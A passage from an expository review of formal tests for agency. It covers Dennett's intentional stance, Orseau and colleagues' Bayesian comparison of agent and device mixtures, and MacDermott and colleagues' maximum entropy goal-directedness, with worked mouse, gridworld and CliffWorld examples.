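# Formal tests for agency applied to thermostats, hurricanes and other physical systems

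## The question, the test systems and the basic concepts

Biology, philosophy, economics and computer science share a loose sense of "agent": a system that steers what happens toward a goal. People and other animals are the standard cases. Several research groups have tried to replace this loose sense with a formal criterion, meaning a definition exact enough that a calculation or experiment on a given system can produce a verdict or a number.

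Even very simple systems can be hard to classify as agents or non-agents. A thermostat holds a room near a chosen temperature, and a hurricane sustains itself for days over warm sea, using the heat to drive its winds. Described this way, both sound as if they have a goal, yet many people hesitate to call either one an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's question of which principles decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) compares a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a living cell. All four can show stable or recurrent behaviour, and the paper finds no consensus on the point at which a self-organising or goal-directed system becomes an agent.

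Researchers want a formal criterion for agency for different reasons. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) is motivated by AI safety. Analysts of AI systems often assume which part of a system is the agent, and a mistake there undermines the rest of the analysis. López-Díaz and Gershenson are concerned with biology, where they see many suggestive descriptions of agency but few experimental thresholds for it.

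Human beings are a poor test of criteria for agency because almost any criterion will classify them as agents. Non-living systems are a better test. Physicists understand the simple ones well, so nobody can attribute an odd result to an undiscovered mechanism. These systems also show separately the features that animals combine. For example, a thermostat corrects errors, a flame maintains its own supply of fuel vapour, and a light ray takes an economical path. A criterion that mistakes one of these features for the whole of agency will wrongly classify a system with only that feature as an agent.

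### Dennett's three stances

Two of the formal criteria grew directly out of Dennett's work, and the others are defined partly in opposition to it. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a person playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, as one would to predict that a branch will break under snow. From the design stance, the player ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that it works as designed. A player who knows the program can then follow its instructions to the next move. From the intentional stance, the player treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, works out the best move given the rules and the aim of winning, and predicts that move.

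Dennett thought the intentional stance was the only practical way to predict the best chess programs of 1971, because they had become too complex for even their designers to follow step by step. It is also the riskiest stance, because its predictions fail not only if the machine breaks down, as those from the design stance do, but also if the design is less than optimal. One person can use all three stances in turn, the intentional stance as the program's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as the machine's repairman.

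Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turned this description of a method into a claim about what it is to have beliefs. He argued that any system is a believer if the intentional strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and that there is no further fact to look for. One objection is that the strategy fits too many things. Dennett recalls an electrician who explained that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one. His more awkward example is a lectern in a lecture hall. Someone who assumes that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there will correctly predict that it stays put.

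Dennett answers that the lectern's supposed beliefs give us no predictive power we did not already have. We already knew that it would do nothing, and chose the beliefs to fit. So the test is comparative, and the intentional stance is justified when it lets us predict something we could not otherwise predict, or could predict only with far more work.

That seems to make agency depend on how clever the observer is. Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street and so do not need to mention beliefs. Dennett replied that such Martians would still miss a real pattern. A broker who orders 500 shares of General Motors makes particular finger movements and sounds, but countless others would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. Anyone who does not see that they are interchangeable has missed that pattern.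 On this view, people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it then succeeds is an objective matter.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives "really there" a more exact meaning. Sending a picture of 900 black and white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of alternating black and white bars with a few stray dots, a rule for the bars plus a list of exceptions is much shorter. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. As stray dots accumulate, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no longer shorter. A pattern can therefore be real and imperfect, which suits a theory of creatures that are only roughly rational.

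Some philosophers deny that predictive success is enough to show that a system has beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, most defenders of the standard theory of action hold that a system must contain the right internal states with the right contents, whatever its behavior. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, is more sympathetic to Dennett but adds a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes, but we can group them by saying that the animal wants food. When one mechanism explains everything a system does, as in Bennett's example of the thermostat, it is much less clear what saying that the system wants something adds.

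Later formal work kept Dennett's emphasis on prediction. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base their measure on the claim that ascribing goals is justified by its usefulness for prediction. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the intentional stance with a counterpart of the physical stance and leave out the design stance. They call the alternative to an agent a "device", a system described directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, without mention of a goal.

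### A mouse, some cheese and the formal vocabulary

In 1971, Dennett gave the example of a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another. We know it will go towards the cheese. Kenton and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues both reused the mouse and the cheese, and a simple version introduces the terms that all these authors use. A mouse starts in the middle of a straight corridor. On each run, someone places cheese at the left or right end, and the mouse goes left or right.

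The mouse's input is the side the smell comes from, and its output is the direction it takes. Its policy is the rule, possibly a random one, for how outputs depend on inputs. "Go toward the smell nine times in ten" and "always go right" are both policies. In Orseau and colleagues' general definition, a policy may also depend on everything that has happened so far.

A utility function represents a goal by scoring outcomes. Here it could give 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it. The utility function alone isn't enough to predict the mouse's behavior, since a clumsy mouse and a perfectly competent one could have the same goal. A prediction also requires an assumption about competence, for example that the mouse makes the better move with probability 0.9.

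Now suppose an observer watches ten runs, with the cheese on the right in six and on the left in four. The mouse reaches the cheese nine times. Its one miss is a right turn when the cheese was on the left, so it turns right seven times and left three times in total. The observer considers a goal hypothesis (the mouse moves toward the cheese with probability 0.9) and a rule hypothesis (the mouse turns right with probability 0.9, wherever the cheese is). These figures are illustrative and do not come from a published result.

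| Hypothesis | Probability of the ten moves | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Moves toward the cheese, 9 times in 10 | 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039 | 3.25 nats |
| Turns right, 9 times in 10 | 0.9⁷ × 0.1³ ≈ 0.00048 | 7.65 nats |
| Moves at random | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 | 6.93 nats |

Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a degree of belief. One multiplies the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data by the hypothesis's prior, that is, by how plausible it was beforehand, and then divides by the total over the hypotheses under comparison. If the observer thought the goal hypothesis and the turn-right hypothesis equally likely at the start, and considers no others, the priors cancel:

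P(goal | moves) = P(moves | goal) ÷ [P(moves | goal) + P(moves | rule)] ≈ 0.99

The probabilities of long records become very small, so researchers usually work with surprise, the negative natural logarithm of the probability, measured in nats. A certain event carries 0 nats and a fair coin toss about 0.69, and the surprises of successive moves add up. Fewer nats mean a better prediction. The goal hypothesis leaves 4.4 nats less surprise than the turn-right rule, which corresponds to odds of 81 to 1 in its favor. The turn-right rule also does worse than random guessing, because it gave high probabilities to its predictions and three of them were wrong. One nat is about 1.44 of Dennett's bits, and a hypothesis that leaves less surprise allows a shorter record of what happened.

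Another rule, "turn toward the stronger smell, nine times in ten", describes a device and mentions no goal, but it gives the ten moves exactly the same probability as the goal hypothesis. No number of further runs of the same kind will distinguish the two, and much of the later argument depends on this. To choose between them, an observer must either bring in a prior preference, such as one for the shorter description, or do an experiment instead of just watching.

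The experiments use causal graphs, which have a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In a similar mouse example, MacDermott and colleagues use three variables: the position of the cheese, the mouse's movement, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. In the corridor example, arrows run from the position of the cheese to the mouse's movement, and from both to whether the mouse gets the cheese.

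An intervention sets a variable from outside, or changes the rule that governs it, to see what else changes. If we only observe the mouse running left, we have some reason to think that the cheese is on the left. But if we put the mouse at the left end ourselves, we learn nothing about the cheese from its position, because we have cut the arrow from the cheese to the movement.

Changing a rule is a better way to distinguish the two hypotheses that tied, since they made the same predictions for every run in the old corridor. Suppose we rebuild the corridor so that the left exit leads to the right end and the right exit to the left end, then give the mouse plenty of runs to learn the change. A mouse whose policy depends on what its moves achieve should learn to turn away from the smell. A mouse with only the smell rule will keep turning toward it and miss most of the cheese.

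### Six systems and no answer key

Six non-living systems serve as test cases. A falling stone follows a path that Newton's laws determine from its starting position and speed. A rock in a pipe, an example from Kenton and colleagues, happens to be exactly the right size to stop the water. A light ray that passes from air into water bends at the surface, and the bent path takes less time than the straight line between the same two points. A thermostat switches a heater on or off according to the temperature it measures. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and draws in the air it burns. A hurricane is a rotating storm that takes its energy from warm seawater.

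The flame and the hurricane are dissipative structures, ordered patterns that last only while energy flows through them. Their inputs and outputs are hard to list because, unlike the stone and the thermostat, they have no surfaces. Dupré (2025) observes that we can count a year's named storms without being able to say exactly where any one of them began or ended, since its air interacts everywhere with the air around it.

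There is no agreed list of which of these systems are agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a very broad sense of agency in which things act on one another wherever there is cause and effect, so agency is almost everywhere. In the narrower sense usual in philosophy, agency is the capacity for intentional action. Donald Davidson thought that the attitudes needed for this required language, which would exclude all non-human animals as well as stones. Recent theories differ just as much. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a minimum that a thermostat fails, because a thermostat compares the temperature with its setting but does not appraise what the difference matters for. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in artificial intelligence extend agency to thermostats and that some in biology equate it with self-maintenance,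 but adopts a richer notion that involves deliberation.

So anyone who says that a criterion misclassifies a system needs to state the standard they are using. One possible standard is what the criterion's proposers meant by agency. Kenton and colleagues write that a test which looks only at actual behaviour may "incorrectly" count the rock in the pipe as an agent. They can call this incorrect because they have already said that accidental success is not what they mean by agency. Failing by this standard is serious for a theory, since its own proposers must accept the complaint, but it doesn't matter to someone who never shared their intention.

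Common judgement is another candidate, but an unreliable one. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944 that people readily describe animated objects in terms of desires and intentions. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) points out, however, that observers do not assign agency to every system that reduces disorder, and that seeing hidden intentions behind everything leads to poor predictions. How well a formal criterion matches ordinary judgement is an empirical question, which Orseau and colleagues left for later work.

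The remaining standard is a rival theory. López-Díaz and Gershenson object that a tendency to return to a preferred state is too weak a condition for agency because it ignores where the preference comes from. A user sets a thermostat's preferred state, while a cell's arises from its self-maintenance. The objection is decisive if their theory is right; otherwise, it shows only that two theories differ. A test therefore gives a false positive when it classifies a system as an agent and some named standard excludes that system. Classifying a thermostat as an agent is a false positive by the standard of *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, but not an error for those in artificial intelligence who already call thermostats agents.

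## The view that an agent is what a goal predicts better than a rule

"It moves toward the cheese" and "it turns toward the stronger smell" predicted the mouse's ten moves equally well, so counting successful predictions could not separate them. Orseau and colleagues break such ties with priors. Their observer groups the rules worth considering separately from the goals worth considering, works out how well each group as a whole predicted the behaviour, and applies Bayes' theorem to get the probability that the system is an agent. The paper is subtitled "A Relative Definition of Agency" because this probability depends on the observer as well as the system. Someone with different background knowledge could start from different rules, goals and priors.

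An observer can describe any physical system as an agent or as a device, and the system's inner workings do not settle which description is better. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2016, includes a neural network that goes directly from a board position to a move and plays at a high level even without searching through possible continuations. Describing the network as a device would require a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while describing it as an agent requires only the rules of Go and the assumption that it wants to win. The intentional stance therefore fits the network well, even though the network only reacts. Orseau and colleagues put a falling stone at the opposite end, because it is easier to predict from Newton's laws, and a thermostat on the borderline.

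### The two mixtures

The definition starts from a system that someone has already marked off from its surroundings. At each time step the system receives an input and returns an output. A device is a function that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next output. The observer gives each device d a prior weight w_d, so that the weights add up to 1, and then averages:

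M_d(outputs | inputs) = Σ w_d × d(outputs | inputs)

This average, the device mixture, is a harder test than using the best-fitting rule. For almost any short record, a large set of rules will contain one that matches it perfectly, but in the mixture that rule shares the total weight with all the rules that would have matched some other record. The same weighting handles Dennett's lectern. The lectern's supposed wish to stay where it is must be given a weight in advance, alongside all the wishes that would have made it move, and has to be compared with the rule "does nothing".

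Agents take more work, because a utility function predicts nothing until someone calculates which outputs would serve it. The observer first needs a model of the environment, which gives the probability of each next input. The value of an output is then the utility it brings at once, on average, plus the value of what comes afterwards. A discount factor γ, which is less than 1, makes distant rewards count for less:

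V(output) = expected [utility now + γ × V(next output)]

The best outputs are those with the highest value. Since real agents make mistakes, Orseau and colleagues add a model of competence known as ε-greedy in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The agent picks one of the best outputs with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε.

Nobody knows ε in advance, so the observer averages over every value from 0 to 1 with equal weight. Take a record of T steps with A possible outputs and a single best one at each step. If the system chose the best output k times, the goal u gives the record a probability of

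π_u = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k) × 1/(A − 1)^(T − k)

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. A faultless record leaves ln(T + 1) nats of surprise, which is the price of not having known that the agent was faultless. Where several outputs tie for best, the agent is equally likely to choose any of them, and that adds some surprise too.

Values of ε close to 1 describe a system that nearly always avoids the best output. Because every ε has the same weight, a mouse that fled the cheese on every run would get the same score under the goal "reach the cheese" as a mouse that always reached it, if there were only two possible outputs.

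The agent mixture averages over the goals on the observer's list, with equal weights if the list is finite:

M_g(outputs | inputs) = Σ w_u × π_u(outputs | inputs)

Working back from behaviour to a goal in this way is known as inverse reinforcement learning. Its usual purpose is to find out which goal a system has, on the assumption that it has one. Here the observer wants to know whether to speak of a goal at all, so the observer gives each mixture a prior probability of one half and calculates

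P(agent | outputs, inputs) = M_g ÷ (M_d + M_g)

Each nat by which the agent mixture does better multiplies the odds on "agent" by e, about 2.72.

The mouse's ten runs can be used to illustrate the arithmetic. The numbers here are made up and do not come from the paper. Suppose "reach the cheese" is the only goal on the list. Nine successes in ten give a probability of 1/11 × 1/10 = 1/110, or 4.70 nats. For the devices, suppose the mouse has one unknown probability of turning right when the smell comes from the right and another when it comes from the left, with all values equally likely. It turned right on all six runs with the cheese on the right, which has probability 1/7, and left on three of the other four, which has probability 1/20. The product is 1/140, or 4.94 nats, and P(agent) is 0.56.

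"Agent" leads slightly because the observer has to learn one error rate for the agent model and two for the device model. If the observer replaces the devices with a single rule, "turn toward the stronger smell", which has one unknown error rate, the models tie again. The criterion favours goals when one goal can replace many separate responses. An animal that only ever meets two situations has few responses to summarise, and Kenton and colleagues make a related objection about systems with very few possible behaviours.

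### A triangle and four balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the method in a gridworld, a simulated map made of square cells. A yellow triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it, and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) sit at fixed places. The experimenter chose the triangle's moves by hand.

As a device, the triangle responds to its own last move and to whatever occupies the cell ahead of it: a wall, nothing, or one of the four balloons. Four moves times six kinds of cell make 24 contexts. A deterministic rule names one move for each context, so there are 4²⁴ such rules, about 280 trillion. To allow for noise, the device mixture gives each context its own unknown probabilities for the four moves and averages over all of them equally. If the triangle was in a context n times, and made the four moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times there, the context contributes a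 factor of

3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! ÷ (n + 3)!

The first move in any context has a probability of 1/4, or a surprisal of 1.39 nats. The surprisal falls each time the move is repeated in that context, and six identical moves have a total surprisal of 4.43 nats.

In the agent model, the triangle has four possible goals. Each gives 1 for reaching a particular balloon and 0 for everything else. The model assumes full knowledge of the map and computes the best moves from every cell.

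| Trajectory | Surprise as a device (nats) | Surprise as an agent (nats) | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changing goals on the way, with a switching prior | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| The same route, without the switching prior | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
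| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

Circling is easy to describe as a rule. A tight loop of four moves in open space would use four contexts about six times each, for which the formula gives about 18 nats over 25 steps, close to the published figure. No balloon explains the loop, so the agent mixture predicts it slightly worse than random guessing, which would give 34.7 nats.

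The calculation also classified the triangle as a device when it turned at every wall it met. Orseau and colleagues remark that the triangle might seem to want to avoid walls, but that the appearance of agency fades once one notices the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". However, avoiding walls was not one of the four goals they tested, so the calculation showed only that the rule predicts the route better than a desire for balloons does.

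The direct route to the magenta balloon favours "agent" by 6.85 nats, or odds of about 940 to 1. The roundabout route to the blue balloon favours it by 11.49 nats, or nearly 100,000 to 1, although the triangle took almost twice as many steps as it needed. The second figure is higher because the route is long and small advantages in prediction add up. On that route, the average log loss per step is 1.09 nats for the agent mixture, 1.27 for the device mixture and 1.39 for random guessing. P(agent) measures how sure the observer should be that a goal is the better description, not how much of an agent the triangle is, so a long enough record of weak goal-seeking can make the observer very sure.

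On random motion, both mixtures predict worse than guessing uniformly among the four moves, which would give a total surprise of about 139 nats over 100 steps. The probabilities are still 0.92 for "device" and 0.08 for "agent", because the definition allows no third answer. The random walker therefore looks like a fairly clear device unless one also checks the raw surprises, which show that neither description found a pattern.

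The choice of agent model matters most when the triangle changes its goal. On this route, it set off toward one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. If the agent model assumes any single goal, much of the route counts as a mistake, and the test classifies the triangle as a device by more than 27 nats. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum pointed out in 2009 that people often change goals partway, and Orseau and colleagues borrowed a technique from data compression to allow for such changes.

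*Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) averages over every possible sequence of models instead of over single models. A direct sum would have far too many terms (four goals over 25 steps make about 10¹⁵ sequences), but the paper's algorithm reaches the same total by updating one weight per model at each step. In the gridworld, the probability of a switch at step t is 1/(t + 1), so switches become less likely as the record gets longer. If an agent never changes its goal, allowing for switches lowers the log-probability of its record by at most ln(t + 1) nats, or about 4.2 after 66 steps. The technique did not combine well with the averaging over ε, so the experimenters used 50 fixed values of ε instead.

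With the switching prior, the surprise on the agent side falls from 92.14 to 30.30 nats, which reverses the verdict in favor of agency. The observer also gets a probability for each goal, updated as the triangle moves. After the triangle changed course, these probabilities settled on the green balloon only once the triangle had entered the middle corridor.

Each change of goal adds a penalty, which keeps an agent with changeable goals from explaining every route. A switch at step 30 adds about 4.8 nats, far more than the 1.39 nats for guessing a single move, so a triangle that changed its goal every few steps would soon look random. The reversal does show, however, that an observer may classify something as a "device" only because their list of agents was too short.

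The method sorts a few simple, hand-made routes much as one would expect, but Orseau and colleagues did not test it on any natural system or compare its results with human judgements. The comparison between agents and devices was also somewhat unequal, because the agent model uses the whole map while the devices get information from only one cell ahead. If a device's input included the direction of the shortest path to the magenta balloon, a simple rule would predict the direct route about as well as the goal does, just as the smell rule predicts the mouse.

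Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, object that these tests used only small gridworlds, and they propose a related ratio that is easier to compute. They ask how likely a policy is to arise from drawing a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it, then divide this by how likely it is to arise from drawing a policy at random. A trained classifier estimates the ratio. In one experiment they generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, found optimal policies for half of them and assigned random policies to the rest. The best predictor of a policy's origin was how often it stayed in the same state, which policies rated as more goal-directed tended to do less. Unlike with the balloon routes, the experimenters could check the results, because they knew how they had made each policy. However, they could check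 only whether a policy had been optimized for a random reward in an abstract network of states, which is very different from a physical system such as a flame or a thermostat.

### Considering every rule and every goal

The table of 24 contexts and the list of four balloons are specific to one gridworld. A general definition must cover all rules and all goals, and the standard way to handle all rules at once is the Solomonoff prior. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) defines this prior as the probability that a universal computer prints a given sequence when its program consists of random coin flips. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit in a rule's program halves the rule's weight.

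Under this prior, if some program of ℓ bits describes the system, the surprise of the whole device mixture never exceeds that program's surprise by more than ℓ × ln 2 nats, however long the record. The observer's initial assumptions therefore matter less as evidence comes in. Goals can have weights of the same kind. No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, so this version of the definition is an ideal.

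The ideal has a weakness that Orseau and colleagues themselves point out. One of the programs on the device side is a general planner, which takes a description of a goal and works out the best moves. A planner with a goal written into it is a device, since it is a rule from inputs to outputs, and it behaves exactly as the agent would. Its length is the length of the goal plus the fixed length of the planner, say c bits. Every agent therefore has a double among the devices whose weight is smaller by a factor of 2^c, and it follows that

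surprise as a device ≤ surprise as an agent + c × ln 2

The reasoning is the same as in the invariance theorem, a standard result about programming languages. The shortest descriptions of a thing in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, because each language can be used to write an interpreter for the other.

How much the limit matters depends on c. If the planner took 1,000 bits, the agent side could lead by up to 693 nats, about twenty times the largest gap in the gridworld. The lead could not grow beyond that, however many games an observer watched a superb chess player win. The value of c also depends partly on which description language one chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that a change of language can alter description lengths by an arbitrarily large constant,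 and that what makes a language "reasonable" is an open problem. In a language with planning as a built-in command, c would shrink to a few bits, and the agent side could never lead by more than a few nats.

Armstrong and Mindermann also show how to convert in the opposite direction, from a rule to a goal. For any deterministic rule, they define a utility function that gives 1 for the move the rule prescribes and 0 for any other. A system that always takes the highest immediate reward will then follow the rule exactly. In a reasonable language, the conversion makes the description longer by only a small, fixed amount. They were asking whether an observer can work out people's preferences from their behaviour, and they concluded that favouring simple explanations is not enough. A goal and its exact opposite can explain the same behaviour about equally simply, if the opposite goal is paired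 with a planner that always does the reverse of what would help achieve it.

Applied to the definition of agency, the recipe lets the wall-following triangle have the goal of moving like a wall-follower. Orseau and colleagues' general definition does not exclude such goals, because they let utility functions score whole histories, including the system's own outputs. The gridworld excluded them only because its list of goals covered just four balloons.

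Orseau and colleagues suggest addressing the limit on the agents' lead with a speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002. It penalises slow programs as well as long ones. In the version that Filan and colleagues introduce, a program's weight is 2^−ℓ divided by its running time, so doubling the running time lowers the weight as much as adding one bit to the program. A device that contains a planner is now penalised for the time its planning takes. If it checks every sequence of ten moves, with four options at each, it must go through about a million sequences. That adds about 20 bits, or 14 nats, to the penalty, and each further move adds two more bits. For this kind of planner, the penalty for redescribing an agent as a device therefore no longer has a fixed upper limit. The speed prior is also computable, although Filan and colleagues could show only that computing their version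 takes at most doubly exponential time.

The remedy introduces its own bias. The definition penalizes devices for every step of computation but doesn't penalize agents for planning, because it specifies an agent by its goal and takes the best moves as given. Any slow rule then gets a smaller penalty when it is described as the goal of following that rule, and everything starts to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues saw the problem and proposed penalizing goals more heavily, for example by giving them a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ.

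This correction only partly works, according to a rough calculation that is not in the paper and ignores small constants. A 100-bit rule that runs for a million steps has a penalty of about 120 bits as a device. As a goal, its penalty is 100 bits at the old weight and 200 at the new one, so the correction rightly classifies it as a device again. But a 15-bit rule with the same running time has a penalty of 35 bits as a device and only 30 as a goal at the new weight, so short, slow rules would still be classified as agents. The extra penalty also depends on the length of the goal's description, not on how much planning the goal requires. "Win at Go" would be penalized no more than an equally short goal that needs no foresight. Orseau and colleagues offer the factor of 2 only as an example, and none of their gridworld classifications depends on it.

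## The view that goal-directedness is a matter of degree, measured by prediction

Orseau and colleagues calculate how sure an observer should be that a system is an agent. MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how goal-directed a system is, using what they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They define a variable in a causal model as goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict the variable well by assuming it optimises that function. The score is how much better this assumption predicts the variable than random guessing does, measured in nats. MEG does not compare the assumption with a list of competing devices, as Orseau and colleagues do.

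### From a causal graph to a number

The observer starts with a causal graph and picks some variables as candidate decisions and others as candidate targets. For the mouse, the decision is which way it moves and the target is whether it gets the cheese. The observer then adds a utility function that depends on the target. This function is a hypothesis about the mouse, and nothing in the corridor corresponds to it.

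MacDermott and colleagues wanted to count imperfect agents as goal-directed too, so they consider every average utility that some policy could achieve, from the worst to the best. Many policies may achieve the same average, so for each average the observer picks the most random one, which has the highest entropy (the average surprise of its outputs). This follows Edwin Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume no more than necessary. Here the observer assumes only the agent's average utility.

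When there is a single decision, these maximum entropy policies all have the same form, known as a Boltzmann policy:

P(output d | input s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) ÷ Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

The sum runs over all the available outputs d′, and E[U | d, s] is the average utility of choosing d after input s. β expresses competence. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it chooses the best output more reliably. A Boltzmann agent makes mistakes less often when they lose more utility, unlike the ε-greedy agent of the gridworld, which makes small and large mistakes equally often.

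Finally, the observer finds the policy in this family that best predicts what the system does, and subtracts the score of uniform guessing. If π is the system's actual policy, the definition is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | inputs) − ln(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

where π′ ranges over the maximum entropy policies, the sum runs over the decisions D, and |dom(D)| is the number of options at each decision.

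Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the utility function gives +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it, and the mouse moves toward it with probability 0.8. The best predictor has β = ln 2. That gives a weight of 2 to moving toward the cheese and ½ to moving away, so the predicted probability of moving toward it is 0.8, matching the mouse's behavior. The average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Uniform guessing gets ln ½ = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, β is infinite, the prediction is perfect and MEG is 0.69 nats.

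A mouse that always turns right is just as predictable, but its MEG with respect to the cheese is zero. It gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would, so no nonzero value of β helps to predict its behaviour. More generally, once the graph and the utility function are fixed, MEG depends on a system's behaviour only through the average utility it achieves. This follows from a short calculation that is not in the paper. The log-probability that a Boltzmann policy assigns to a system's behaviour is, on average, β times the utility the system gets, minus an amount that is the same for every system. MacDermott and colleagues informally describe MEG as showing how likely it is that a policy's performance was an accident.

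A system that follows the rule "turn toward the stronger smell" gets as much cheese as one that pursues the goal, and MEG gives both the same score, 0.69 nats. Orseau and colleagues used priors to break that tie, but MEG does not. A system with a high score can therefore also have a short description as a device.

### Three proved properties and an awkward symmetry

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by a nonzero constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. A measure based on utility needs this property because the units of utility are arbitrary. Earlier methods of inverse reinforcement learning lack it if one plugs in a utility function and leaves β at 1. The mouse that always gets its cheese would then have an average log-probability of −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, even though its behaviour is the same. MEG avoids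 the problem because β adjusts to the scale of the utilities, halving when they double.

The constant may also be negative, which turns a goal into its opposite. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 nats for the goal of getting it, the same as a mouse that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They suggest making the score negative when the system does worse than random, for anyone who finds this odd, but kept the unsigned version for simplicity.

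The second result is that MEG is never below zero and never above the sum of ln |dom(D)| over all the decisions. A random policy scores zero. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal one, or the only worst one. Ties lower the score, so a perfect agent with four options, two of them tied for best, gets ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 nats instead of 1.39. The maximum also rises with the number of decisions and options. Ten choices between two options allow up to 6.9 nats, compared with 0.69 for a single choice, so the raw scores of a simple system and a complicated one are a poor guide to which pursues its goal more faithfully.

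The third result is that MEG is zero for any utility function the decisions cannot affect. A cockerel that crows at every dawn is highly predictable, but the sun rises whether or not it crows. If utility depends only on the sunrise, every policy earns the same average utility. The only maximum entropy policy is then the random one, which is also the baseline MEG uses for comparison.

### When the goal is unknown

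An observer who does not know a system's goal can specify just the variables the goal might concern, then take the highest MEG over all utility functions of those target variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, rescaling reduces the utility functions to three cases, in which the mouse likes cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care. The targets may include variables the system cannot influence, as long as they also include one it can. For example, the targets for a system that follows instructions must include the instruction, because what counts as success depends on it.

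MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about means and ends. If the mouse's moves can affect its health next week only through what it eats today, then its MEG with respect to today's meal is at least as high as its MEG with respect to next week's health. This is because any utility function for next week's health can be turned into one for today's meal by averaging over what each meal is likely to lead to, and the MEG for today's meal already takes every such function into account. The result is convenient because evidence of a distant goal has to show up in nearer variables. It also means that one cannot tell from the score whether the mouse wants the meal for its own sake.

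### The cliff experiments

For problems with many steps, MacDermott and colleagues compute the maximum entropy policies by working backwards from the last decision, then adjust β until the predicted average utility matches the actual one. This gives the correct answer if the utility function is known. If it isn't, they use a small neural network as the utility function and adjust its weights as well. In that case the result is only a lower bound, because the search can stop before it finds the best utility function.

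They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff between them along the top row. Wind carries it one extra square up with probability 0.3. It gets a reward of +10 on a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

In one experiment they took an ε-greedy policy and increased its error rate ε from 0.1 to 0.9:

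| ε | MEG for the actual reward (nats) | MEG for the best goal found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero, as one would hope. The slight rise at the end of the middle column may occur because MEG is unsigned, so picking the best move less often than chance also raises the score. This would happen at ε = 0.9 if the agent has four moves and its errors fall only on the three worse ones.

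The gap between the columns is more surprising. At ε = 0.1 the agent still makes the best move nine times in ten, yet the reward it was following predicts its behavior only 2.4 nats better than guessing, while the goal found by the neural network does 26.1 nats better. This is probably because of the cliff. An ε-greedy agent makes mistakes at the edge as often as anywhere else, so it loses much of its reward, and a mediocre average reward is easy to reach by accident. So a system can have a low MEG for a particular goal because it makes a different kind of mistake from the kind a Boltzmann policy allows for.

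In the other experiment the policies were optimal, and the task became easier as the goal region grew from one square to four along the top row and the back column:

| Length of goal region | MEG for the actual reward (nats) | MEG for the best goal found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
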